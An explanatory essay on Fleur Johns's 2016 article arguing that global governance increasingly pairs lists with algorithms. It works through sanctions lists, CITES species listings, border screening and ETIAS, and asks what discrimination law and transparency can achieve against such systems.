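# Fleur Johns's "Global Governance through the Pairing of List and Algorithm" (2016)

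## The article and its central claim

"Global Governance through the Pairing of List and Algorithm" is an article by the international lawyer Fleur Johns about global governance, the rule-making and decision-making that states, international bodies and private firms carry out across borders. Johns argues that this work increasingly depends on a written list joined to a coded procedure for processing data. The list may name terrorist suspects or endangered species, and the procedure may pick out airline passengers for questioning or estimate where an animal lives. Johns calls the combination the "list-plus-algorithm" and examines it as a form of law, although most lawyers associate that word with treaties and court judgments.

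Johns was a professor of law at the University of New South Wales when the article came out. She had earlier practised as a project finance lawyer in the United States, and in 2025 she became dean of Sydney Law School (University of Sydney, *Professor Fleur Johns returns to lead Sydney Law School*, 2025). A law blog posted the abstract on 2 October 2015 and described the article as forthcoming. The geography journal *Environment and Planning D: Society and Space* published it in 2016, in volume 34, issue 1, pages 126–149, according to the University of Sydney's staff profile *Professor Fleur Johns*. This account relies on the abstract, a 2014 essay in which Johns set out the same idea, her later interviews, and passages that other scholars quote from the article.

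Johns's thesis, stated in the abstract (2015), is that global governance, including the governance of illicit activities, increasingly involves some pairing of list and algorithm. The abstract names five fields where this happens (environmental conservation, migration, nuclear non-proliferation, humanitarian aid and counter-terrorism) and adds that the list-plus-algorithm is, "it seems, displacing rival juridical forms on the global scale". A juridical form, or legal form, is the shape in which law operates, such as a treaty or a judgment. Johns argues that a list can be one too.

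According to the abstract, the article begins with a typology of the governance work that list-plus-algorithms do, then follows knowledge from the list into an algorithm and back. Johns criticises international lawyers for relying on transparency as the remedy, and asks instead how these devices bring "peoples, places and things into lawful relation". For example, two strangers on the same sanctions list share a legal position, and a bank that holds money for either of them has duties as a result.

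### Lists and algorithms

Johns uses "list" to mean a written series of separate items, such as names or species, with no narrative connecting them. A sanctions list names people or bodies against whom states take measures such as asset freezes and travel bans. The sanctions list most important to Johns's argument began with United Nations Security Council Resolution 1267 of October 1999 and covered people and bodies associated with Al-Qaida, Osama bin Laden or the Taliban. A watchlist names people whom officials want to check, monitor or stop, often without telling them. *The Turn to Data Analytics and International Law* (Johns 2014) mentions the no-fly list and terrorist watchlist of the United States, as well as WorldCheck, a private database of "heightened-risk" individuals and businesses that many governments consult.

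Johns describes an algorithm as an encoded procedure or set of mathematical rules for processing data, and adds that such procedures can often modify themselves as new information arrives. A rule that flags every ticket paid for in cash would be an algorithm. So would a program that works out from past cases how much weight to give cash payment and revises that weight the next month.

Johns's article was the last of seven in a special issue, "The Politics of the List", which supplied a theory of the list. In their *Introduction*, de Goede, Leander and Sullivan (2016) present the issue as a change of perspective. They observe that researchers usually study the people behind a list or the criteria for getting onto it. The contributors instead start from the list itself, as a technique for knowing and governing. The three editors describe this approach with a phrase borrowed from Johns, to "remain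 in the register of the list".

On this account, a list first draws a boundary. The word descends from *liste*, a border or strip, and in Dutch and German it still means a frame as well as a list. The world is continuous, so somebody has to divide it into items before anybody can write them down. The sociologist Urs Stäheli, another contributor, calls this step "making listable" and regards it as a political act, because it settles which parts of the world are worth listing. People argue later about whether a particular person belongs on a watchlist, and by then they take for granted that "person of interest" is a category to which people can belong.

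A list also groups its entries under one heading, which makes them comparable and countable, however little they had in common before. The historian of science Ian Hacking, whom de Goede and colleagues cite, traced the birth of statistics to such lists, including municipal lists of deaths, births and fires. The editors give a more contentious example from de Goede and Sullivan's (2016) article on security lists. De Goede and Sullivan argue that the UN sanctions list helped to constitute Al-Qaida as a coherent global body, rather than just recording its members, by placing scattered local groups in relation to one another. This is easiest to accept as a claim about law and administration, because banks and border officials in every country now had to treat the groups as parts of one thing, whatever ties they had beforehand.

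Finally, a list contains no reasons. The editors think this non-narrative form distinguishes the list from other techniques of governing. An entry based on a court's findings looks the same as one based on a rumour, and de Goede and Sullivan describe how speculative allegations come to seem solid and objective once they are in list format. This also makes a list hard to contest, because someone who objects to a bare name must first find out the argument for including it, whereas a court judgment sets out an argument that an opponent can attack.

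The editors use these points to challenge a distinction drawn by Umberto Eco, the novelist and theorist of signs. Eco separated practical lists, which record a finite number of known things, from poetic lists, which suggest something too large to count. The special issue largely tries to show that official lists, which appear to be practical, are more inventive and more chaotic than they look.

### Why Johns writes of a pairing

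In Johns's account, lists are flourishing alongside algorithms rather than being replaced by them, while other kinds of law give way. Johns describes the combination as a convergence of ancient and modern technique. De Goede and colleagues likewise argue that the powers of lists in general are "enhanced, not eroded" when lists become digital and are combined with algorithms.

In the protection of wild species, lists and algorithms influence each other. The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) protects animals and plants by listing them in appendices, and the member states decide together which species go in each. A proposal to add or remove a species must include evidence. Johns reports that this will typically include the output of species distribution modelling, in which software estimates where a species is present or absent. An algorithm therefore helps to decide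 which species are listed, and listing prompts further modelling. In Johns's words, CITES listing "both triggers and is informed by" the analysis.

Both the list and the algorithm are needed. The software produces an estimate that has no legal force until the member states act on it, a step that someone who studied only the algorithm would miss. The appendix has legal force but contains no method for finding out how a species is faring, so someone who studied only the list would take its contents as given.

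Digitizing lists changes them in ways that help explain why their reach has grown. Anthony Amicelle and Elida Jacobsen, also writing in the special issue, traced how the lists of sanctioned people that banks must observe went from cumbersome paper to consolidated electronic files. Banks could then combine these lists with other files and filters, and the combination shaped their daily practice. But Stäheli argues that algorithmic indexing produces highly unstable lists, unlike the fixed index of a printed book. Pairing list and algorithm therefore still produces a list, but a short-lived one.

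Anna Leander's neighbouring article on whitelists of approved private security companies gives the clearest small example of a list displacing other legal forms, though it involves no algorithm. Several sets of standards apply to these companies, and how the standards relate to one another is a difficult legal question. With a whitelist, nobody needs to answer it, because checking whether a company is on the list is enough. The standards remain in force, but people no longer reason from them. Johns claims that something similar is happening on a much larger scale, with algorithms involved.

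### From the Mekong dams to the 2014 essay

Johns came to study algorithms through a joint project on hydropower dams in the Mekong basin, which she recalls in a long interview, *Encounters in International Law* (Du and Johns 2026). Tens of millions of people depend on the river, and dams alter its sediment flow and fish migration. In many countries, conflicts over these effects would end up in court. In Thailand, Laos and Cambodia, and to a lesser extent in Vietnam, the researchers found that they often became disputes about scientific and financial models. Johns grew interested in models as a means of governing and a setting for conflict. She studied a class of algorithms that modellers use to capture uncertainty, and this led her to the algorithmic side of governance more generally.

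Johns had given much the same account two years earlier. In Ravn and Johns (2024), *Digital Humanitarianism*, she says that debates about resources and dispossession were "being displaced into various forms of technical debate", either because of political obstacles or because legal claims were hard to pursue. Her 2015 abstract applies the same verb, "displace", to legal forms. In the Mekong, however, people turned to technical argument because legal and political routes were already obstructed, and nothing in either interview suggests that models had displaced the courts. The larger thesis raises a similar question, since a list-plus-algorithm may spread either because it displaces other forms of law or because those forms were never much use in the field concerned.

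Both interviews are recollections from a decade or so after the events, but the dates support them. In *On Failing Forward*, Johns (2015) records that she did the fieldwork with four colleagues between 2011 and 2013. That article examines two dams in Laos, Nam Theun 2 and Xayaburi, and makes an argument about economic policy: market-minded development projects failed to transform the country as promised, which did little to discourage the next project. The essay that set out the list-plus-algorithm appeared soon after the fieldwork, on 17 April 2014, in a series of short papers from the European Society of International Law.

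Johns opens the essay with a flight she had taken. A friend had booked it and paid in cash, then dropped out of the trip, and Johns had asked for a special meal. Border-security software may weigh details like these. She then notes that lawyers had written a good deal about data analysis from the standpoint of privacy, data protection and human rights, but rather little about the legal forms that were spreading along with it. She calls one prominent form the list-plus-algorithm. Johns wants to know what sort of law is at work when a cash payment, a meal order and a list of names together determine which queue a traveller joins, whereas a privacy lawyer would ask whether an agency may hold the data about the payment.

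### The kind of evidence behind the claim

Johns makes a stronger claim in the article than in the earlier essay. In 2014 Johns wrote that the list-plus-algorithm was "recurrent" in several areas of international law. In 2015 Johns wrote that it was displacing its rivals, with "it seems" as the only hedge. The first claim needs examples, and the essay gives them for migration, conservation and counter-terrorism, three of the five fields in the abstract. It mentions humanitarian aid only in passing and does not mention nuclear non-proliferation. Johns's blog post *We're all data now* comes a little closer to the humanitarian field. It describes the UN's Global Pulse initiative, which mines digital data for signs of hardship and directs resources accordingly, but does not say that a list is involved.

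Displacement is harder to show because it is a claim about change over time. Testing it would mean comparing, in each field, how often authorities used to act through treaties, judgments or reasoned decisions with how often they now act through lists and algorithms. CITES is itself a treaty, and the 1267 List exists because of a Security Council resolution, so in both cases an older legal form created the list and still supports it. Johns's thesis fits these cases better if "displacing" refers to the daily work of deciding who or what the law reaches than if it means that treaties and resolutions are disappearing.

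Johns's article makes a conceptual argument and illustrates it with documents. It includes no experiment, survey or measured rate of error. Her interview with Du explains why she would not consider that a defect. Speaking of her work in general, she says that she handles cases as a lawyer trained in the common law does. A social scientist would worry about whether a case is representative, but Johns treats it as a "point of re-entry" into a question too large to tackle whole, and does not expect it to prove a generalisation. On that reading, the CITES example is good evidence that a list and an algorithm can feed each other and have legal effects together. It does not show how common such pairings are, or whether they are growing relative to other forms of law.

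## How a list and an algorithm together sort people

No booking detail in Johns's 2014 essay is suspicious by itself, but Johns writes that such details may "bring someone to attention" when software combines them with other factors.

### The loop

The process starts with a list. Officials can check whether a passenger's name is on it, but they can also use data about the people already listed, including their ticket payments, routes and seat bookings with companions. The software compares a new passenger with these records and with those of other people officials have dealt with before.

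The software then pools the data traces that travellers leave and groups similar records into clusters. If a passenger's data correlate strongly with past cases, an officer may send her to a slower queue or an interview. The officer's record may later support a new entry on a list, which becomes another past case.

The comparison can serve many purposes at once. Johns quotes a trade magazine's description of a US border programme that identifies terrorists, sex offenders and immigration violators, among others. These groups belong together only because the same lists and software deal with all of them, not because a single idea of wrongdoing connects them.

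American documents confirm the first part of the loop. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs the Automated Targeting System, which compares information about travellers and cargo with law-enforcement and intelligence data, according to DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017). In another privacy assessment, DHS adds this system to the authorised recipients of its copy of the government's terrorist screening database, so the list feeds directly into the comparison.

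Officials can also single out people who are on no list. The US Transportation Security Administration ran the Quiet Skies programme for travellers who might pose a risk but did not appear on government watchlists. According to the House Oversight Committee (2025), it used travel patterns and behavioural indicators to select people for extra scrutiny by air marshals.

As an example of an algorithm feeding back into a list, Johns points to the UN's 1267 List, because governments that nominate people for it may draw on automated searches of public sources. *The Techno-Legal Co-production of Terrorist Suspects* (Anwar and Klonowska, 2025) describes a clearer case, the American programme Skynet, in which analysts trained software on the phone records of known Al-Qaeda couriers to produce a new list of suspects. None of these examples documents the whole loop, from list to algorithm and back,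 within one system.

### A worked example

A simplified example, which is not Johns's own, shows how the loop can affect a passenger. Real systems use far more data. Suppose software gives each traveller two scores between 0 and 1, one for how unusual the booking is and one for how unusual the route is. Four people on a watchlist have average scores of (0.8, 0.6). The software treats this average as the centre of a cluster and flags anyone within a distance of 0.3.

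Passenger A scores (0.5, 0.5). Her distance from the centre is √(0.3² + 0.1²), or about 0.32, so she passes. Officials then add a fifth person to the list, who scores (0.3, 0.6). The average of the first score falls to (4 × 0.8 + 0.3) / 5 = 0.7, while the second stays at 0.6. Passenger A is now √(0.2² + 0.1²), or about 0.22, from the centre, so the software flags her, although she has done nothing new and nobody has changed the rule.

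The table adds two more travellers, and a further step in which officials put A on the list because of the flag.

| Traveller | Scores | Four people listed, centre (0.8, 0.6) | Five people listed, centre (0.7, 0.6) | Six people listed, including A, centre (0.67, 0.58) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.32, passes | 0.22, flagged | now on the list |
| B | (1.0, 0.8) | 0.28, flagged | 0.36, passes | 0.40, passes |
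| C | (0.4, 0.5) | 0.41, passes | 0.32, passes | 0.28, flagged |

After the fifth person is listed, the rule stops flagging B and starts flagging A. Listing A then leads the rule to flag C, so if A was harmless, a false alarm about one stranger has led to a flag against another. The fifth person is himself 0.4 away from the centre that his own listing helped to set, so the rule would not flag him, though officials could still find him by name.

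The people in a cluster also don't need to have a trait in common. When the centre is at (0.7, 0.6), the software flags both A and a traveller at (0.9, 0.7) because each is near the centre, which is an average and may not describe any real person. The two travellers are about 0.45 apart, further than the rule allows between a traveller and the centre. They cannot know that they belong to the same group, and Johns expects that most passengers will never learn why they ended up in a particular queue.

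All this depends on the software recalculating the centre as new data arrive. Johns assumes that it does, and writes of "continual, automated optimization". If an agency calculated the centre once and kept it for five years, passengers would face something much closer to an old-fashioned profile.

### Clusters and profiles

A profile is a fairly stable description of a type of person, such as a young man travelling alone on a one-way ticket. Officials can write it down, critics can object to it, and a traveller can tell whether he fits. Johns concludes that pairing a list with an algorithm is not just a new version of profiling. Security lists name suspects, but in her account officials mostly look for a brief coincidence of times, places, contacts and payments that has some mathematical association with past events, rather than for other people of the same appearance or ethnicity.

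In *Virtual Borders* (2021), the legal scholar Dimitri Van Den Meerssche found designs of this kind in two border-control pilot projects funded by the European Union. One of them, iBorderCtrl, would calculate a risk score for each traveller while passing possible new risk patterns to an analytics tool, so every crossing could affect how the system scored later travellers. A data analyst at Frontex, the EU's border agency, told him that with machine-learning tools "you are not really profiling", because the systems look for relations and are "in a sense blind" to personal features.

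The analyst's remark and the project documents are good evidence of what the designers intended, but not of how a working system would treat people. Van Den Meerssche's own account also gives a reason to doubt that such a system is blind, since he reports that the patterns in iBorderCtrl could involve gender, nationality or ethnicity. A system that takes ethnicity as an input is not blind to it, and its clusters can depend heavily on race even if they keep changing.

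### What discrimination law can reach

Johns's example of the older kind of profiling is the case of Rosalind Williams Lecraft, a Spanish citizen originally from the United States. On 6 December 1992 she got off a train at Valladolid with her husband and son, and a police officer asked for her identity card but nobody else's. When she asked why, he told her he had to check people like her because many of them were illegal immigrants, and that the Interior Ministry had ordered checks on "coloured people" in particular. She lost in the Spanish courts. The Constitutional Court reasoned in 2001 that the police had used race merely as a sign that someone was more likely to be foreign.

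The UN Human Rights Committee disagreed in *Williams Lecraft v. Spain* (2009). It accepted that identity checks to control immigration serve a legitimate purpose, and that different treatment is lawful if the criteria are reasonable and objective. But it said that physical or ethnic characteristics should not by themselves count as signs that someone is in the country illegally. Although there seemed to be no written order to stop black people, the Committee held Spain responsible because the officer had acted as if there were one and the courts had defended his criterion. The Open Society Justice Initiative, which had helped to bring the case, describes the Committee in *UN Human Rights Committee Finds Discrimination in Racial Profiling* as the first international tribunal to declare that racially motivated identity checks violate the right to non-discrimination.

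Johns argues that lawyers have remedies for such wrongs, including rights claims, reporting duties and random checks, but that these suit a stable profile. The facts support her on proof. Williams Lecraft could see that the officer had stopped nobody else, and he told her his reason. Passenger A sees only a queue, and the officer in front of her may know only that the software flagged her. Discrimination is hard to prove even when a person makes the choice. The European Court of Human Rights gave its first judgments on racial profiling in identity checks in October 2022, and Farrior, in *Introductory Note to Basu v. Ger. and Muhammad v. Spain*, says they raise serious questions about evidence. The court found a violation unanimously in one case and rejected the other by four votes to three.

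On the substance, though, the Lecraft decision is more useful against algorithms than Johns suggests. Spain made a statistical argument that skin colour was a reasonable indication of foreign origin. Software relies on the same inference when it gives weight to ethnicity because ethnicity correlated with something in past cases. The Committee rejected that inference where race was the decisive factor, without asking whether the officer's idea of a likely immigrant was stable.

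Discrimination is harder to detect when the data contain a proxy for race or religion instead of recording it directly. Johns's list of traces includes meal choices, and ordering a halal or kosher meal strongly suggests a passenger's religion. Anwar and Klonowska found that growing a beard was among the publicly mentioned signs of radicalisation for a French watchlist concerned almost entirely with Muslims. *Digital Racial Borders* treats racial discrimination as a present danger of border systems, which increasingly rely on machine learning and automated decisions.

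Lawyers can respond by testing results instead of rules. Suppose that over a year the software flags 6 in every 100 travellers from one ethnic group and 2 in every 100 from another. A court could ask the agency to justify the gap without knowing where the centre of the cluster was on any particular day. The cluster's shifting membership would not matter, because the court would count the people flagged and would not need to describe them as a type. Williams Lecraft made a related argument, that apparently neutral rules on identity checks fell disproportionately on people with certain physical features. The Committee did not need to rely on this argument because it had concluded that the officer chose her solely because of her race.

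Johns's essay does not consider this kind of test, which is a good answer to her where harm follows race, nationality or another legally protected characteristic. The test still needs data, so an agency that holds none on ethnicity cannot make that comparison. Nationality is easier to count, but differences in how nationalities are treated are harder to judge because border law already treats them differently, for instance by requiring visas from some and not others.

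The test does not help people whose only common feature is the way the software treats them. Travellers who pay cash and change their bookings are not a protected group, and A could not learn from a fair average across ethnic groups whether officials had good reason to stop her. Van Den Meerssche similarly argues that bringing outcomes into line with the categories of discrimination law is valuable but leaves "an excess that remains elusive". Johns is therefore right that discrimination law cannot deal with everything a cluster does, but it can still address racial discrimination even when clusters move.

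### Who can redraw the line

Lawyers might instead treat the problem as one of scope. A rule is over-inclusive if it catches people it should not, such as a harmless passenger A, and under-inclusive if it misses people it should catch. As usual repairs, officials could clarify the instructions to the designers, remove bad examples from the training data, or let people complain to a human reviewer. In the worked example, cutting the distance from 0.3 to 0.2 would let A through.

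Johns objects that this assumes the people who notice the harm can also redraw the line. A feels the delay but does not know about the distance of 0.3, and the programmer who could change that number will never meet her. The official who added the fifth name changed her treatment without touching the software, and probably without knowing it. Johns also cites the geographer Louise Amoore, whose interviews with designers of security software suggested that they could decide whether to keep or drop an element partly by whether the result looked "pretty" on the screen.

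This is an argument about how organisations divide their work, and Johns says only that the right alignment of abilities "seems improbable". A legislature could require one agency to record false alarms, hear complaints and instruct the programmers. The iBorderCtrl design went a small way in this direction by including a screen where border managers could write rules and mark risk factors, but it had no such screen for travellers, who would feel the mistakes most directly.

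Politicians can also abolish a sorting system that they lack the technical skill to adjust, though they then lose whatever it did well. Kristi Noem, the US secretary of homeland security, decided to dismantle Quiet Skies in June 2025, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairman Green Applauds Secretary Noem's Move to Dismantle Quiet Skies Program* (2025). The committee's Republican chairman made the partisan complaint that the programme had become a "political watch list".

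Johns adds that a software contractor may not much care whether a product recommends goods to shoppers or sends airline passengers for intensive screening, since either way the job is to deliver a service efficiently. This helps to explain a phrase that de Goede and colleagues quote from the 2016 article, in which the list-plus-algorithm produces global governance as a "delivery mechanism". They do not expand on the phrase, but read alongside Johns's earlier essay, it suggests that governing comes to mean getting a decision to the right place quickly, with less argument about whether the decision is right.

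Johns concedes that efficient delivery can do good. Data analysis may direct resources to where they are most needed, and lists help states implement global norms at home, which is welcome if the norms themselves are good. She also warns that lists and algorithms can create blind spots, encourage passivity and legitimise domination even when nobody misuses them.

### Co-patterning as a legal relation

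Johns's most original suggestion is that passengers on an aircraft may also be "co-patterners", people whom a system places in the same data pattern for purposes of government. Lawyers usually see passengers as individuals, each with a contract with the airline and certain rights against the state, relations that Johns calls vertical. She thinks the horizontal relation between co-patterners may prove as significant in law as the relation between fellow citizens or fellow consumers.

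In the worked example, A and the fifth listed person are strangers, yet his listing changed how officials treated her. Anwar and Klonowska draw a similar contrast with the older practice of guilt by association, in which a suspect's brother or friend came under suspicion. Now it may be enough to live in the same city as a suspect, fly about as often and make a similar number of calls a day.

Whether this is a legal relation depends on how strictly one uses the term. Ordinarily, a legal relation involves rights and duties, as between a buyer and a seller. A owes the fifth person nothing, so she could not sue him over her delay. Co-patterning is closer to membership of an insurance pool, where one driver's accidents can raise another's premium, except that drivers know they are insured. Johns's claim is plausible if it means that officials' lawful treatment of one person depends on data about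 others. Giving co-patterners claims on each other would require new law, and in Johns's account people have yet to grasp the idea's legal importance.

De Goede and colleagues also quote her phrase "expansive shallowness" for the logic by which the list-plus-algorithm connects people, places and things. Again they leave the phrase largely unexplained, but it describes the worked example well. The cluster can include any number of travellers from any country, and the software needs only two scores for each, without establishing what they believe, whom they know or what they intend.

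Johns hopes that people might make use of these thin connections. In a passage from the 2016 article quoted by Anwar and Klonowska, she calls for "horizontal inquiry and organising" instead of a search for the puppet-master behind each decision. Van Den Meerssche is much less hopeful, arguing that groupings which form and dissolve with the data cannot sustain lasting solidarity because their members have no shared experience to organise around. His objection is strong where people never learn that they were grouped. People in a cluster may also never be in the same place, unlike the airline passengers in Johns's own example, who can see and talk to one another. She observes that something funny or tragic on board occasionally makes passengers aware of each other as more than individual customers.

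## What sanctions, species and border lists show about transparency

Johns looks to connections among the people affected because she doubts transparency, the remedy that international lawyers usually favour. Lawyers want people to be able to see the rules and decisions that affect them, and Johns observes that they now treat this as a "meta-principle" of international law. In her 2014 essay she considers how well transparency works for the 1267 List and CITES. States keep much of the evidence behind the sanctions list secret. In CITES, few of the people who rely on species models can follow how the software works.

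### Secrecy and the 1267 List

Any UN member state can nominate a person or body for the 1267 List, and a committee with the same fifteen members as the Security Council decides by consensus. The nominating state has to describe the nominee's association with Al-Qaida or another group the list covers. It also has to supply specific information and identify its type, such as intelligence, court records, media reports or the nominee's own admissions.

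Johns thinks states use data analysis at this point. An official who needs to show an "association" can use commercial software that crawls the web and searches unsorted public text for links between people. The committee might then learn that the information came from the media, but not what the software counted as a link. Johns writes that such analysis "frequently comes into play", but she cites a general handbook on computational counter-terrorism, not the file of anyone on the list. Her account is plausible, but outsiders can't tell how often states use such software without seeing the nomination files.

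The list is still in use. In 2011 the Security Council moved the Taliban to a separate list, and the original now covers Al-Qaida and Islamic State (ISIL). Everyone on it faces an asset freeze, a travel ban and an arms embargo, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends 21 Entries* (2026).

Since 2008, following litigation, the sanctions list has included narrative summaries of the reasons for each entry. Johns finds them "less revealing than deflective" and compares them to a bedtime story. A summary describes who someone is and what he did, which encourages readers to trust that officials know him. It also draws attention away from how officials came to suspect him, which may have been only because his name turned up in a pattern.

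A recent entry shows what she means. On 26 March 2026 the committee listed an Iraqi man whom it described as a senior leader of the group and its financial management officer. The UN Security Council (2026) published details including his mother's name, and a link to the summaries of reasons. The allegation is clear, but a reader cannot tell from the entry whether it came from a captured account book, an informant or phone records matched by software. Still, "deflective" seems a little harsh, because a man who had never handled money for the group would at least know which claim he had to deny.

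He could also ask for a review, a remedy that Johns's essay leaves out. The Security Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson in 2009 to examine petitions from people and organizations that want to be removed from the list. The Ombudsperson consults the states concerned, does independent research and interviews petitioners (Office of the Ombudsperson, 2024), then reports to the committee. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep it or a member refers the case to the Security Council.

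By 26 September 2024, the Office of the Ombudsperson had accepted 111 petitions. In its 26th report, the office counted 100 cases that had gone through the full process. Petitioners won 70 of these and lost 30. The successful petitions removed 65 individuals and 28 entities from the list.

A success rate of 70% doesn't mean that 70% of entries were wrong. People with strong cases are more likely to petition, and some may win because they have since left a group they did belong to. The figures do show that individual review can change the outcome, even on a list that relies partly on secret information.

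The Ombudsperson's success is some evidence against Johns's wider suggestion that lawyers' usual methods may be inadequate, but it does little to support transparency. The office keeps a petitioner's name confidential while it considers the case, unless he asks otherwise, and the public never sees the intelligence. The process helps him because an independent official can question states on his behalf.

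### Complexity and divided expertise in CITES

CITES regulates trade in about 39,000 species. Nearly 1,100 are in Appendix I, which bans commercial international trade, and most of the others are in Appendix II, which allows it under permits. To add a species, a government must submit a proposal at least 150 days before one of the treaty's main meetings, held about every three years. The member states can then adopt the proposal by consensus or a two-thirds vote.

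A modeller builds the species distribution models that support such proposals by combining records of where a species has been found with data on conditions there, such as temperature and rainfall. Software fits a statistical relationship between the two and uses it to score how likely the species is to live in other places. The modeller may then choose a cut-off score, above which a place counts as part of the range.

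These choices can matter a great deal. Suppose a model divides a country into squares of 100 square kilometres. If 400 squares score above 0.5 and 250 score above 0.7, the range is 40,000 square kilometres with the lower cut-off and 25,000 with the higher one. The second map makes the species look much closer to extinction, although its actual distribution is the same. A delegate who sees only one map cannot tell how much the result depends on the cut-off.

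Johns's evidence that even scientists struggle with the software comes from a survey that the ecologist Lucas Joppa and colleagues published in *Science* in May 2013. *Scientists and software* (Ahmed, McInerny and colleagues, 2015) later reported the survey in full. The researchers interviewed 19 scientists and then put 50 questions online for a month in the summer of 2011. They invited more than 130 people in the field to take part and to recruit others, and also posted links on blogs and user forums. In all, 364 people completed the survey, 73% of them from academic institutions.

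The main results concern why scientists trust a program. In a magazine article, Joppa, in *Lucas Joppa examines how misplaced trust amongst scientists could affect scientific models*, gives these figures:

| Reason for choosing the software | Share of scientists |
|---|---|
| Other researchers had validated it in peer-reviewed publications | nearly 30% |
| A close colleague recommended it | 18% |
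| Someone recommended it personally | 9% |
| They had validated it against other methods themselves | 8% |
| The developer is well respected | 7% |

Among users of "click and run" programs, which require no coding, the share who relied on peer-reviewed validation rose to 57%. Joppa thinks this trust is misplaced because reviewers of scientific articles rarely examine the code. He admits that as a doctoral student he too read the paper describing an algorithm but never checked whether the program implemented it correctly.

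Johns quotes the *Science* article's conclusion that many modellers were "unable to interpret the original algorithms", and she reasons that CITES delegates must understand even less. This inference is sensible, but the researchers surveyed modellers, not delegates. Ahmed and colleagues estimated that 34,779 people had published in the field, and a random sample of about 380 would give a margin of error of five percentage points. The survey had close to that many respondents, but they joined through colleagues and blogs, so the sample was not random.

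The full results are also less bleak than the passage Johns quotes. Ahmed and colleagues report that 281 of 358 respondents went back to the original papers on the methods they used, and that 73% were comfortable writing code in R. Etherington (2017), in *Species distribution modellers who don’t code, want to code!*, reanalysed the survey data and found that most respondents preferred software controlled through code. Many gave transparency as a reason, and nearly half of those who preferred other software wanted to learn to code.

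People can reduce the obstacle in CITES. Training helps a biologist check a model, and a government can ask a second team to rerun it with different settings. Neither would help someone on the 1267 List, because even a trained analyst can't check a file that a state refuses to hand over. Publishing a species model's code, though, would do little for a delegate who couldn't read it, which is why Johns thinks disclosure can fail even when nobody is hiding anything.

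### What the species list leaves out

A later study checked which species CITES had missed. Researchers from the University of Oxford, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) and other bodies started with the IUCN's Red List, which records how close species are to extinction. From 38,245 species that were threatened or nearly so, they selected 21,745 that trade might be helping to endanger. They then classified each species as likely to be threatened by international trade, unlikely to be, or lacking enough information to tell. CITES covered 1,307 of the 2,211 species in the "likely" group, or 59%. Of the 904 it did not cover, 370 were in the two highest categories of extinction risk.

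The gap has more to do with politics than with software. Only governments can propose species, and they often choose ones that live in their own territory or that a campaigning organisation has taken up. Even a perfectly transparent distribution model wouldn't show why nobody had proposed a particular fish. By focusing on the model, Johns leaves out the earlier and perhaps more important choice of which species to propose, though that choice is close to what Stäheli calls "making listable".

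Whether the researchers' method itself pairs a list with an algorithm depends on the version. In the original study, people did most of the classifying. They read about and classified 12,395 species, well over half, while a program sorted 9,320 by fixed rules. The researchers also tested a more automated version, which agreed with their earlier classifications for 77% of the animals.

The United Kingdom presented the method to the treaty's Standing Committee in CITES's *Identifying species likely threatened by international trade on the IUCN Red List* (2023). The paper suggested that researchers could repeat the automated analysis after each main meeting and give governments an updated list of candidates. If governments used the results to propose species for CITES listing, an algorithm's analysis of one list would lead to changes in another, which would fit Johns's description fairly well.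 The loop would be complete only if CITES listings then influenced the Red List and so the next round of results.

This version would also be much easier to inspect than the systems that worry Johns. The researchers published their decision tree and code, so a government could find out why the method classified a species as it did. The method cannot flag a species that the Red List has not assessed, and some assessments are old. But CITES delegates can read about these limits in the same two-page paper that recommends the method. This suggests that a list paired with an algorithm need not be obscure.

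### ETIAS: a watchlist beside an algorithm

Johns's article predates the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), so calling the system a list-plus-algorithm extends her idea beyond what she claimed. Under ETIAS, travellers who need no visa, such as British tourists, will have to apply online and pay €20 before visiting 30 European countries, according to Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*.

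The legal basis for ETIAS is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018). Software will compare each application with existing police and border databases, a watchlist and a set of screening rules. The watchlist will cover people whom the authorities suspect of terrorism or other serious crimes, or have reasonable grounds to believe will commit them. *The ETIAS Screening Rules and the ETIAS Watchlist* defines the screening rules as "an algorithm enabling profiling", which compares an applicant's details with indicators of security, illegal immigration or high epidemic risk. Officials will build these indicators by combining details such as age range, nationality, place of residence and occupation.

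The list and the algorithm are less closely connected than in Johns's account. Both check the same application, but the regulation does not provide for training the screening rules on the watchlist. They may be linked indirectly, because officials will use statistics about past refusals to define the risks. A refusal that began with a watchlist match could enter those statistics and so affect later applicants who are not on any list.

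The word "profiling" also seems to contradict Johns's view that a list combined with an algorithm is not a profile, but this is weak evidence because EU data protection law uses the word for almost any automated evaluation of a person. The stronger evidence is that ETIAS officials will write the indicators down and revise them deliberately, so the indicators will resemble a traditional profile more than a cluster that shifts with each new record. Discrimination law should therefore be easier to apply to them. The regulation already prohibits indicators based on information that reveals race, ethnic origin or religion, although a person's city of residence may still be a fairly good clue to all three.

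Applicants also get more protection than the airline passengers in Johns's essay. If the software finds no match, it issues the authorisation automatically. If it finds one, staff at a central office check it, and if they confirm it, officials in a member state examine the application. Those officials must assess the individual case and may not refuse an application automatically because it fits a risk indicator. Refused applicants are told the ground for the refusal and can appeal in the country that made the decision, under its law.

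The usefulness of an appeal depends on what went wrong. Karaiskou and Vavoula's *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* examines remedies for both automated data matching and automated risk assessment. If the software confuses an applicant with a suspect of the same name, she can probably correct the mistake with her passport and fingerprints. If she fits a risk indicator, the data on her age, job and home town may be correct. She would then have to argue that these facts do not make her a risk, and officials can give "security risk" as the ground without telling her which indicator she matched.

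Nobody has yet been able to test these safeguards. Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported in August that the launch had slipped indefinitely. In mid-October, *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (Corry, 2026) reported that the official application site was still closed and that no launch date had been confirmed. The regulation is good evidence of how legislators intend ETIAS to work, but only experience will show whether national officials examine matches carefully or simply approve what the software suggests.

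### The "hopeless hope" and Johns's alternative

Johns calls transparency a "hopeless hope" in the 2016 article, which de Goede and colleagues quote in their introduction. Johns adds in the abstract that lawyers have become more preoccupied with transparency just as the chance of seeing clearly through these systems has almost disappeared.

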